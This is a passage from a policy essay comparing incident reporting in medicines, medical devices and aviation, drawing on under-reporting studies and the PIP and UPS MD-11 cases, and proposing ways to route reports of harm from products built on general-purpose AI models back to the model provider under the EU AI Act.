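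Each company must consult staff representatives and write rules on how it will honour these protections. Each member state must also name a body that employees can complain to, and nobody may penalise them for complaining. Member states may extend the protections, for example to civil or criminal cases.

A company gets less protection than its staff. The regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, so the rule against using a report in administrative proceedings doesn't clearly cover the repair shop. Article 16 also doesn't stop authorities from taking any action that safety requires, so they could presumably make the mechanic retrain before he inspects another engine.

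### Why accident investigators are independent

If the oil had caught fire and badly injured passengers, the event would have been an accident, and Regulation 996/2010 would also have applied. It requires each member state to have a permanent safety investigation authority, which investigates accidents and serious incidents to prevent others, not to apportion blame or liability. Police and prosecutors can run their own inquiry at the same time.

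Safety investigators have to find out why a mistake was possible and whether someone else could repeat it, whereas an inquiry into blame can stop once it has identified who broke a rule. They need witnesses to speak openly, and a mechanic who expects investigators to pass his words to a prosecutor may say as little as possible. The law therefore restricts the use of witness statements outside the safety investigation, although a court or another competent authority can order disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

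Investigators also have to be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator approved the design, licensed the airline and set the inspection intervals, and any of those decisions may have contributed to the accident. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, for example, Indonesian investigators listed mistaken assumptions in the aircraft's design and certification among the causes. The EU's AI Act has no comparable separation for general-purpose models, since the AI Office both receives the incident reports and enforces the rules.

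The maker's engineers usually serve as technical advisers because they know the design best, but they don't control the investigation. While it is open, the maker can't get information about it from the EU's shared database. The engineers may learn a great deal as advisers, but they need the investigators' consent to disclose it.

Safety investigators can issue recommendations, but they can't ground an aircraft or order a repair. The recipient of a recommendation has 90 days to tell them what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing. If they recommend a new oil pipe, EASA decides whether to make the change compulsory.

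## How much do these systems miss, and how late are they?

For medicines, the usual estimate is that about 94% of side effects never reach an official reporting system. Figures for devices and aircraft are less complete, and many are American. Reports that do arrive can be months late, contain too little information to investigate, or go to a manufacturer that wrongly decides the fault is harmless. Boeing made that mistake with several reports before a cargo plane crashed in November 2025 and killed 15 people.

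### Side effects that nobody reports

The 94% comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had searched intensively for side effects, so it was possible to work out what share had not reached a local, regional or national reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%.

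Doctors also fail to report most serious side effects. In general practice they missed 80% of serious cases, compared with 95% of all side effects. In hospitals, the median share of serious cases that went unreported was 95%. In nineteen studies that each looked at a particular drug and a particular serious reaction, the median was 85%.

The review is 20 years old. Hazell and Shakir suggested that internet reporting and direct reports from patients might help. Both are now normal in the EU, so under-reporting may be lower today. But newer studies still find very low reporting rates. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of Canada's 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme.

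Severe skin loss is hard to overlook, and doctors usually suspect a drug. Most of those Canadian cases must therefore have been missed because people who suspected a drug didn't report it. Reporting can be more complete than this. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, though a single centre is a poor guide to the average hospital.

### What hospitals report about devices

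*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about medical devices. About 45% had come across a harmful event involving a device, and 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of surveys, and results varied widely between surveys. Still, most health professionals who come across such an event seem never to have reported one.

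Šimunović, Kranjčec and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of health care professionals’ incident reports on medical devices in Croatia*, found that the national agency received 85 reports from health professionals between 2012 and 2021. It received 10 in 2019, when Croatian hospitals treated more than 700,000 inpatients.

*Quality analysis of manufacturer's incident reports regarding medical devices* (Simunovic, Kranjcec and colleagues, 2023) counts 108 reports from manufacturers to the same agency in 2019. Some hospital staff presumably complained to the manufacturer or its distributor instead, so the agency's 10 reports understate how often hospitals report problems. Even so, the total is very small for a country of that size.

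The team's two papers disagree about whether Croatian law required these reports. One describes reporting by health professionals as legally binding, with no penalty for failing to do it, while the other describes it as voluntary. If the first is right, the unenforced duty achieved very little.

The reasons for not reporting are similar across studies. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a review of 30 studies, lists fear of punishment and uncertainty about what to report. Šimunović and colleagues add lack of time and a feeling that nothing will improve. They also cite research in which staff usually didn't report safety problems they could fix themselves. The nurse in Porto, for example, solved her problem by fetching a second infusion pump, and a report would mainly have helped patients elsewhere.

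For medicines, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that their earlier review strongly linked under-reporting to what professionals know and believe about reporting. A legal duty can make clear whether a doctor is supposed to report, but it doesn't give her time to do so. It may also add to her fear of punishment unless the law protects her, as aviation's just culture rules do.

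### Late reports

The largest study of lateness, *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025), covers 4.4 million reports from manufacturers to the US FDA from September 2019 to December 2022. It compared the day the manufacturer learned of each event with the day FDA received the report. American manufacturers generally have 30 days to report.

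| Time taken to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The journal's publisher announced that more than 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline (BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*). That total includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, about 600,000, or 16%, were late. Two thirds of those were more than six months old when the FDA received them, and 1,004 of the late reports concerned deaths.

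For high-risk devices, 22.4% of reports were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. More than half of all late reports came from three manufacturers and involved 13 devices, so the deadline itself is probably not the obstacle. According to MedTech Dive, Everhart and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend that FDA send warning letters and follow up on them.

Many of the same companies sell devices in Europe, so late reporting is unlikely to be confined to the United States. But the American percentages can't be applied directly to Europe, because the EU has shorter deadlines and different enforcers, and nearly two thirds of the American reports concern malfunctions, some of which wouldn't count as serious incidents under EU law. The study also relies on the manufacturers' own dates, so a late report could appear on time if the company recorded learning of the event later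 than it really did.

### Reports that nobody can use

Two assessors at the Croatian agency scored the 85 reports from health professionals for completeness. They put 52 in the bottom category and rated 4 excellent. Almost half of the reports were on the form for medicines, which lacks fields for much of the information a device investigation needs. Fewer than half gave a serial or lot number, without which manufacturers often dismiss a case as impossible to investigate. In about two thirds, the reporter didn't know where the device was.

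The manufacturers' own reports were better, and three quarters of their initial reports scored good or excellent. More worryingly, only 56% of their final reports properly answered whether the manufacturer knew of similar incidents. Simunovic and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition of "similar". Manufacturers tended to call incidents similar only if they had exactly the same root cause. A pump maker could investigate ten sudden shutdowns, find ten slightly different causes, and answer each time that it knew of no similar incidents.

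Companies sometimes make their reports useless on purpose. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators.

### Where a legal duty would help most

A simple model helps to show where the losses occur:

share reaching the maker = share noticed × share attributed to the product × share reported × share relayed

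Each share counts only the cases that got through the previous step. Suppose people notice 80% of a drug's side effects, suspect the drug in half of those, and report 15% of the cases in which they suspect it. That gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.15, or 6%, which matches Hazell and Shakir's median. If 90% of these reports reach the maker, it learns of 5.4% of cases. The shares in this example are invented, and only the 6% median comes from evidence.

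A maker can still discover a side effect when only 5.4% of cases are reported, if enough people suffer it. With 200 cases, the maker should receive about 11 reports. With 20 cases, it will probably receive one or none, and the chance of three or more is about 9%. Under-reporting therefore tends to delay discovery, and more patients come to harm in the meantime. If the maker starts to investigate at the tenth report, an average of 185 patients will have had the side effect by then (10 ÷ 0.054).

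| Improvement | Share reaching the maker | Patients affected by the tenth report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 185 |
| Noticed: 80% to 100% | 6.8% | 148 |
| Attributed: 50% to 75% | 8.1% | 123 |
| Reported: 15% to 45% | 16.2% | 62 |
| Relayed: 90% to 100% | 6.0% | 167 |

In this example, a duty to report does the most good because reporting is the step with the lowest share. Tripling any of the four shares would triple the total, but a share that is already 90% can rise only slightly. A law can also do less to improve the first two steps, because requiring people to suspect the right product doesn't make them able to.

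The same 6% could also result if people noticed 30% of cases, attributed 40% of those to the product and reported half of the attributed cases. Perfect reporting would then only double the total. Studies that measure only the overall loss don't show which step loses the most cases. The Canadian skin cases suggest that, for dramatic reactions, it is reporting. For a drug that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack, most cases are probably lost before that step, because heart attacks are common and few doctors would suspect the drug.

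The answer also depends on which company needs the report. If pump makers passed on only 10% of relevant reports to the firm that supplied the infusion pump's battery, and the other shares were the same as in the first example, that firm would learn of 0.6% of cases. Tripling the share that hospitals report would raise this to 1.8%. A relay duty that raised the share pump makers pass on from 10% to 90% would bring it to 5.4%. So the relay duty could help a supplier at the end of a chain more than the duty to report would, provided that companies obey it.

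### A maker with something to hide

In the model, a report counts as a success once it reaches the maker. The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows why that may not be enough. For several years PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, although the private body that checked its products had approved only medical-grade silicone. Thousands of women around the world were harmed, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025).

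Reports helped end the fraud. The French regulator noticed a rise in reports of ruptured PIP implants, inspected the factory in March 2010 and took the implants off the market. But by then the company had been selling them for years. Implants of every make sometimes rupture, so a surgeon who removed a torn one had little reason to suspect the filling. To see the pattern, someone had to compare PIP's rupture rate with those of its competitors.

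PIP already knew what was in its implants, so it would not have wanted to act even if surgeons and distributors had reported every rupture to it. Such reports also have to reach someone else, preferably someone with the power to inspect factories.

The Commission traces the PIP scandal and others over metal hip joints and surgical mesh to weaknesses in the old device rules. These included too little reporting by manufacturers after sale, weak supervision of the bodies that approved devices, and poor coordination between countries. The current device regulation replaced those rules, so PIP is evidence about the earlier system, where reporting was already mandatory but worked badly.

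### Seven reports and the wrong conclusion

UPS Flight 2976 crashed on 4 November 2025 while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, after its left engine tore off the wing. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground (Homendy, 2026, *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*). The aircraft was an MD-11, a cargo jet originally made by McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997.

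Each wing engine hangs from a structure called a pylon. At the rear of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing fastens the pylon to the wing. On this aircraft, cracks had started at a groove inside the bearing's outer ring and split the ring in two. The damaged bearing put extra stress on the lugs, and eventually both broke.

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found ten earlier failures of the same bearing on other MD-11s. Boeing knew of seven. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, knew of four, including two that Boeing also knew of. Neither knew of the remaining one. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) describes how Boeing responded.

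| Date | What happened | Boeing's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An airline reported a broken ring and a bent lug | Recommended replacing the parts. Investigators found no sign of a formal safety review |
| August 2007 | FedEx reported a broken ring to the FAA | Approved the repair, apparently without knowing that the ring had broken |
| September 2007 | A repair shop found a broken ring and a cracked lug | Reviewed the case and called it "not a safety issue" |
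| May 2008 | | Told airlines about a redesigned bearing without the groove, but not about the cracked lug |
| February 2011 | By now Boeing had received three more reports | Updated its letter, again without mentioning damage to the lugs |
| 2014 | | Asked to postpone the first specialised inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The FAA agreed |
| December 2022 | FedEx had another failure and told neither Boeing nor the FAA | |

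The 2011 letter notified airlines of four failures on three aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, the letter included Boeing's view that a broken bearing would not result in a "safety of flight condition". Boeing believed that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine on. The cracked lug from 2007 came from an aircraft with only 6,058 flights, which makes the later decision to wait for 29,260 flights look bad in hindsight.

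Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, told reporters that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin had already described failure of this kind of bearing ring as a safety of flight condition (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure. A Boeing director testified that he couldn't explain why the company had formally reviewed some cases and not others, and that all of them would be reportable by today's standards.

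Those who relied on Boeing then made the same misjudgement. UPS read the letters in 2008 and 2011 and decided to do nothing. According to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026), UPS executive David Springer testified that the letters made the problem sound "almost benign". UPS has an interest in blaming Boeing, and it never required the closer inspections that Boeing had recommended (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*). But Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the danger. Investigators didn't expect to publish their final report before late 2026, so their account of the causes may still change.

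More reports to the FAA might have helped a little. An NTSB member said that all ten failures should have been reported to the FAA, while FAA officials replied that the four reports they received, spread over years, were too few to show a trend. Even ten would have been few, and inconsistent part names made the records hard to search, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. After the crash, UPS found broken rings on three more of its own aircraft, so some failures had gone unnoticed.

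Seven out of ten is a far better rate than for medicines, although it covers only the failures that investigators could find. The crash still happened because Boeing misread the reports it had. A tighter deadline wouldn't have changed that, even under the EU's rules, because Boeing had concluded there was no unsafe condition to report. Someone outside the company would have needed to see the cracked lug and ask whether the other one would hold.

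### What reports achieve

Reports lead to fixes even in systems that miss most events. Of the 85 Croatian reports, 34 met the legal test for a reportable incident. Five of those led the manufacturer to take corrective action, such as a recall, and it recorded 13 more as evidence about the device's risks. These are useful results from so few reports, and they suggest that Croatian patients lose some protection when hospitals don't report incidents.

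Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year under a formal agreement. An FAA manager testified that about half concern potential safety issues, and that 50 to 100 of these result in airworthiness directives. That is roughly one directive for every 40 to 80 reports sent. The figures cover one very large American manufacturer, and they can't show how many of the faults would have been found without the reports, for instance in Boeing's own tests.

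A design change doesn't guarantee safety either. Boeing had redesigned the bearing by 2008 in response to the early MD-11 reports. But in its 2011 letter, Boeing recommended fitting the new version only when an old bearing was no longer usable, and it didn't forbid airlines to fit another of the old type. After the crash, the FAA approved a plan requiring airlines to replace the bearings every 4,000 flights.

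Everhart and colleagues accept that FDA often acts on its device reports, despite the gaps. An editorial published with their study argues for relying less on reports and searching data hospitals collect in routine care for signs of harm. Such searches could find cases that a duty to report can't catch because nobody suspected the product.

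## Could companies that build on or use AI be required to inform the model provider?

The EU could require a company that builds on a general-purpose AI model to forward complaints about suspected failures to the model's provider, much as medical device distributors must forward such complaints to the manufacturer. A model provider could also write this duty into its contracts without waiting for a law. Lawmakers would have few precedents to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* has 105 entries on serious incident reporting, and 78 record that no rule exists.

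Medicines, medical devices and aviation have four ways of informing the manufacturer about a failure. Device distributors forward complaints to the manufacturer. A drug company is treated as knowing whatever its contracted partners know. Device authorities pass hospitals' reports back to the manufacturer, and airlines report directly to the company that designed the faulty part.

### A missing allergy

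Suppose a hospital in Lille uses a tool that condenses a patient's record into one page. A six-person firm in Estonia built the tool on an American company's model, which has systemic risk under the AI Act, and buys access to the model through a cloud reseller. The firm sells the tool as an administrative aid, so suppose too that it is neither a medical device nor a high-risk AI system.

On Monday 1 March 2027 the tool summarises a 60-page record and leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor relies on the summary and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The patient has a severe allergic reaction and spends three days in intensive care. On 3 March a hospital pharmacist compares the summary with the full record and finds the omission. The hospital complains to the Estonian firm the next day.

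The model may have dropped the allergy, the firm may have instructed it to list only current problems, or the firm's software may have cut off the last pages before the model received them. The hospital can't tell which happened, and neither can the model provider without the firm's help.

The tool may still have contributed to the harm even though the doctor could have read the whole record. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which covers high-risk systems, gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical scan and leads a physician to choose the wrong treatment. The Commission counts the misreading as an indirect cause of the harm, and the same reasoning fits a faulty summary.

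Today the firm could correct its instructions without telling anyone. French law requires the doctor to report the reaction, but as a suspected side effect of amoxicillin. The antibiotic's maker could therefore read about the case in EudraVigilance without the model's provider hearing of it.

### Forwarding complaints

A rule based on device law would require the Estonian firm and the cloud reseller to forward complaints. The reseller's position is similar to a device distributor's. The firm is more like a device manufacturer because it makes the finished product, and device law does not require manufacturers to inform the suppliers of their parts. Lawmakers would have to add that duty.

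A company would have to inform the model provider when it received a complaint that the model's output had caused serious harm or could have done so. Like a device distributor, it would forward the complaint whether or not it agreed, even if it suspected that its own instructions to the model were the cause. The company isn't well placed to judge the cause, because it can't see inside the model and has an interest in what the cause turns out to be.

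The firm could inform both the reseller and the model provider, in case one of them ignored the complaint. If it had 24 hours to do so, which is how the draft guidance interprets "immediately" for deployers, the model provider would hear by 5 March. If the firm had to tell only the reseller, the complaint might wait in a support queue over the weekend and reach the model provider on 8 March.

This design fits the way people already complain. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider in 81% of cases, the manufacturer in 26% and a government agency in 10%. The company closest to the user of an AI product has often built it on someone else's model, so many complaints will go to that company.

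Article 25 of the AI Act, which covers supply chains, mainly concerns high-risk systems. To require companies to inform the model provider, lawmakers would have to extend those rules to every product built on a general-purpose model, or add a reporting duty to the Act's chapter on those models. Until then, a model provider could include a clause in its contracts requiring customers to report suspected serious harm, and require resellers to include the same clause in theirs. Most providers write their own terms of service, so a small customer would have to accept the clause or go elsewhere. Enforcement would be weaker than under a law, since a provider may not want to cut off a paying customer for failing to report. The licence for downloadable model weights could contain the same clause, but the provider might not know that a company was using them.

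### Counting a partner's knowledge as the provider's

Medicines law makes the manufacturer responsible for reporting. An equivalent rule for AI would place that duty on the model provider, and its deadline would start once a contracted partner had the minimum facts, whether or not the partner passed them on. Those facts might be a reporter, the product, the faulty output and the suspected harm.

If the Estonian firm counted as a partner, the model provider's 15 days would run from 4 March to 19 March. If the firm waited until 25 March to mention the complaint, the provider would be six days late. Model providers would therefore insist on fast reports, as drug companies do.

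This would also correct a weakness in providers' incentives. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a model provider does not have to report a case it never hears about, so the reporting deadline gives it no reason to find out. Providers do have other reasons to want to know, such as their reputation and the chance to fix the model.

But the comparison with medicines is weaker than it looks, because the medicines rule covers partners that work on the drug company's behalf. The Estonian firm is a customer, perhaps one of many thousands that signed up online. If a model provider were held responsible whenever a customer failed to report an incident, it might turn small customers away or demand intrusive access to their data.

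A more workable rule would cover resellers that handle customer support for the model, and perhaps the largest customers. In the Lille case, the rule would help only if the firm told the reseller.

Signatories could accept a new definition of awareness when the Code is next revised, but binding every provider of a model with systemic risk would require amending Article 55 of the Act. Contracts with model providers could follow the safety data exchange agreements that drug companies use, though a contract can't change when a legal deadline starts. For example, a reseller might promise to forward serious complaints within one working day and to compare its list of reports with the model provider's every month.

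### Reports sent back by an authority

If AI law copied the duty on device authorities, national authorities and the AI Office would have to inform the model provider when they received a report about a product that contains a general-purpose model.

An authority can inform the model provider only if it knows whose model is in the product. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems identifies a product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. None of these necessarily shows which model the product uses.

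Suppose the hospital in Lille reports to a French authority on 4 March. The authority asks the Estonian firm which model it uses, receives an answer on 11 March and informs the model provider the next day. An extra line on the form identifying the model could save most of those eight days.

A bigger problem is that the hospital has no duty to report to an AI authority, because the tool isn't high-risk. It might report to a health authority instead, or to nobody. A single place to send all reports would help. Wei and Heim describe how the US Coast Guard runs one that receives reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the right agency.

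*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing regulators may be able to deal with many of the harms that a reporting system uncovers, without new AI-specific powers. A health authority could warn hospitals about the tool, but it probably couldn't make an American company fix its model, so it would still need to pass the report on.

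The EU would have to amend Article 73 to make authorities inform the model provider. The Commission could achieve part of this without legislation by adding the model's name to its form and including model providers in the alert system that the draft guidance mentions. Contracts can do little because authorities aren't party to them, but a company could at least promise in its contract to send its model provider a copy of any report it makes to an authority.

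### Reporting straight to the model provider

An AI version of the aviation rules would require the hospital and the firm to report when they suspected that the model's output had endangered someone, and would require the model provider to run a system for collecting the reports.

The pharmacist in Lille could then write to the model provider on 4 March, the day the hospital complains to the firm, but she would need to know which company provides the model. Medicines come with a leaflet that lists where patients can report problems, and the firm could similarly display the model's name and a reporting link in its tool.

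The model provider would still need the firm's help to investigate. Just as an aircraft maker can ask for the broken part, the provider could ask for the text that the firm's software sent to the model, with the patient's name removed, and the summary that came back.

The Code of Practice doesn't require signatories to run a direct reporting channel, but requiring one would be a small change. China already requires providers of generative AI services to give users a way to report problems, under a 2023 regulation that Wei and Heim cite. Requiring hospitals to use the channel would need legislation.

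A model provider could open a channel for reports of harm now and contractually require its customers to use it. Wei and Heim found in 2025 that some developers had no such channel, and that some existing forms had no question about what harm had occurred.

Quality standards can help companies collect reports but can't make anyone send them. EN 18286, a European quality management standard for AI providers, is meant to support Article 17 of the Act. That article requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for monitoring their products after sale, reporting serious incidents and communicating with customers. A company with such procedures should be able to handle a hospital's report, but the hospital's duty to inform that company comes from Article 26 of the Act. Article 17 applies to the maker of the finished system, so the Estonian firm could have an excellent quality system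 and still never contact the model provider.

### Who would know, and when

The table assumes that each rule covers the Lille tool and that everyone complies. The last column shows when the model provider's initial report to the AI Office would be due under the Code.

| Rule | Estonian firm knows | Reseller knows | National authority knows | Model provider knows | Report to AI Office due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
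| No relay duty, as now | 4 March | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Firm must forward complaints | 4 March | 5 March | Perhaps never | 5 March | 20 March |
| Firm's knowledge counts as the model provider's | 4 March | Perhaps never | Perhaps never | 5 March, if the contract allows one working day | 19 March |
| Authority must inform the model provider | 4 March | Perhaps never | 4 March | 12 March | 27 March |
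| Hospital must report to the model provider | 4 March | Perhaps never | Perhaps never | 4 March | 19 March |

Direct reporting is the fastest route, but only by a day, and it depends on a busy hospital knowing whose model it uses. Under a forwarding duty, the hospital only has to complain to its supplier as it normally would. A forwarding duty therefore seems likely to bring in more reports, which matters more than a one-day delay.

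The two rules would also back each other up, since the hospital's report would get through even if the firm didn't report. None of the rules would have worked if the pharmacist hadn't checked the record.

### What the reports are for

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and dams. They identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system has to make. The right-hand column applies them to the Lille case.

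| Choice | Options | For a report to the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments | Hospital and firm to model provider |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Serious harm and near misses |
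| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for companies, voluntary for patients |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Investigation, and a warning to other customers |

Whether the goal of reporting is learning or accountability affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes. A model provider can't fine a company that reports to it, but under the Code the provider must then report to the AI Office within 15 days and describe the chain of events. The Estonian firm would know that a frank message to its supplier could reach a regulator about two weeks later.

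Michael Chatzipanagiotis addresses this conflict in *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (2026). According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), he argues that the Act should follow aviation in separating reporting from liability and having independent authorities investigate. Ansari adds that when the same bodies operate, regulate and investigate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

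The case for independence is weaker here than in aviation in one respect, because the AI Office doesn't approve models before sale, so it has less to defend. But it does supervise the companies, and a serious accident could embarrass it if it had examined the model and found nothing wrong.

Independence might also make companies more willing to cooperate. Wei and Heim note that the American accident investigator, the NTSB, can't punish anyone and lets outside parties take part in its investigations, which gives companies access to information they want. But no agency could investigate every faulty summary, so independent investigators would suit a disaster, or a fault that had harmed patients in many hospitals.

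CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends an independent investigation agency. Its *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), written for American policymakers, proposes mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and an accessible channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. CSET argues that none of the three is enough on its own. It cites healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

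Experience in aviation and rail also suggests that voluntary reporting schemes are hard to copy. NASA runs one for American aviation staff and has received more than two million reports since 1975. It removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone, with some exceptions. NASA's similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener to join, because these companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models.

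A legal duty applies whether or not companies want to report. Wei and Heim cite a study of American rules that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. The rules reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care.

A good rule would send serious cases to both the model provider and an independent outside body, which is where CSET wants reports to go. In the Lille case, an outside body could warn other hospitals but couldn't fix the model. The provider could fix it, but might treat each report as an isolated case, as Philips did with its early foam complaints.

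### Untrained users and too many reports

Organisations that use AI far outnumber airlines, and few of their staff know how a model works. Sidhu and colleagues find little research on how to help people with limited technical knowledge report incidents.

The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for staff in different jobs. Lawmakers could list the events that must be reported, as aviation law does. A list for hospitals might include an AI-generated summary that omits an allergy, mixes up two patients' details or includes a made-up test result. A pharmacist doesn't have to understand the model to recognise any of these errors. The duty to report could apply only to organisations that use AI in their work. Patients could still report voluntarily, as they can with medicines.

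The objection that AI errors are difficult to notice is harder to answer. Readers cannot tell from a fluent summary that anything is missing, and the pharmacist looked only because the patient fell ill. Many people with a recorded penicillin allergy can tolerate the drug, so the same omission might have no visible effect on the next patient.

Hospitals could look for hidden errors by checking a random sample of summaries against the full records. If one summary in 500 omits an allergy, a hospital that checks 20 a week would find about two omissions a year. Fifty hospitals doing the same would together find about 100. The model provider would then learn roughly how often the error occurs, which it can't learn from complaints alone.

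The model provider could also receive more reports than it can assess. The number would depend heavily on which complaints must be forwarded. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model writes 50 million summaries a year across all the products built on it, and users complain about one in 1,000. A duty to forward every complaint would bring the provider 50,000 a year, or 137 a day. If one complaint in 100 involves serious harm or a near miss, a duty to forward only those would bring 500 a year, or about ten a week.

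The difficult part of setting that threshold is deciding whether to include near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Excluding near misses would greatly reduce the number of reports, but it would also discard most of the evidence. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a 2025 follow-up from CSET argues for mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, however minor. A compromise would be to require reports of serious harm and of near misses in which only luck or an alert person prevented serious harm, while other reports could be voluntary.

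A reporting requirement has to be worded precisely, because companies exploit vague rules. When American law was unclear about which documents on safety defects car makers had to hand over, some denied that defects existed or gave misleading answers. One later recalled cars for a problem it had said was unrelated to safety.

Large model providers can probably manage a few hundred serious reports a year. They already screen their traffic automatically, although Sidhu and colleagues warn that the resulting alerts create a lot of work for the people who check them. Business customers could combine repeated complaints about the same fault into one report, as long as they said how many there were. But reports can pile up unassessed, as they did at Roche. A duty on customers to report therefore makes sense only if the provider has a duty to assess the reports.

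### Lawsuits and trade secrets

The Estonian firm has good reasons to keep quiet. The patient could sue, and a written admission that the summary left out her allergy would help her case. The hospital might cancel its contract. A full report would also show the model provider how the firm instructs the model. Those instructions may be the most valuable thing the firm owns, and the provider could use them to launch a rival tool.

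A firm that considers only its own finances will report if:

chance of being caught × fine for staying silent > expected cost of reporting

Suppose reporting would cost the firm €10,000 on average, in lost business and legal risk, and the firm had a 5% chance of being caught if it didn't report. For reporting to be the less expensive choice, the fine would have to exceed €200,000, which could bankrupt a six-person firm. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to €2,000, a fine of just over €40,000 would be enough. The same fine would be enough without that protection if the chance of being caught rose to 25%, for instance because the hospital had to report separately.

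A model provider's report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal points out, and lawmakers could specify that the same applies to reports from companies that build on the model. They could also bar courts from using these reports as evidence of fault. The patient could still sue and rely on her medical record, the faulty summary and the pharmacist's testimony.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the details the firm wants to hide are often the ones the model provider needs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, says companies may under-report if they fear exposing intellectual property. It suggests varying the level of detail depending on whether a report is for publication, reproducing the fault or a court case. It also recommends broad categories instead of free text, so that each category contains enough reports to hide any one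 of them.

Reporting only a category, such as "omission from a medical summary", would protect the patient's and the firm's confidential information, but nobody could reproduce the fault from the category alone. The firm could first report the category and the harm, then send the instructions and text only if the model provider asked for them. A rule that reports may be used only for safety purposes, as in aviation, would bar the model provider from using the firm's instructions in a competing product, although the firm might struggle to prove a breach.

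### Should companies get the same protection as pilots?

*Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's aviation regulation as evidence that a law can require reporting without punishing the reporter, and suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. But the aviation regulation defines a reporter as an individual, while the duty in Article 73 falls mainly on companies.

Protecting companies from any penalty when they report promptly would weaken one of their main reasons to be careful. A company decides how much to test its product and saves money by testing less. With full immunity, it could sell an untested tool, wait for the first injury and then report it. A pilot, by contrast, gains nothing from misreading an instrument, and may have little control over the long shift or confusing display that contributed to the mistake. If the airline punishes her, other pilots learn to hide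 their mistakes.

Narrow exemptions can have a similar effect. Some American states excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts where the encryption key was also stolen. Wei and Heim cite a finding that complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole.

Companies do need some reassurance, because they also stay silent when they fear the consequences. One option is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. An authority couldn't use the Estonian firm's report against it, but could fine the firm if other evidence showed that it had never tested the tool on long records. This would be hard to apply fairly, since the authority could learn from the report where to look for that evidence.

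A simpler option would be to reduce the fine for a company that reports promptly. Article 99 of the AI Act already has national authorities consider whether a company disclosed an infringement itself. The reduction shouldn't apply if the company was grossly negligent, had concealed earlier cases or had left a known fault in place.

Employees have a much stronger claim to the protection that pilots get. The pharmacist in Lille may have to reveal that a colleague didn't read the record, and an engineer at the Estonian firm may have written the instruction that removed the allergy. Wei and Heim note that fear of reprisals persists even in anonymous reporting systems.

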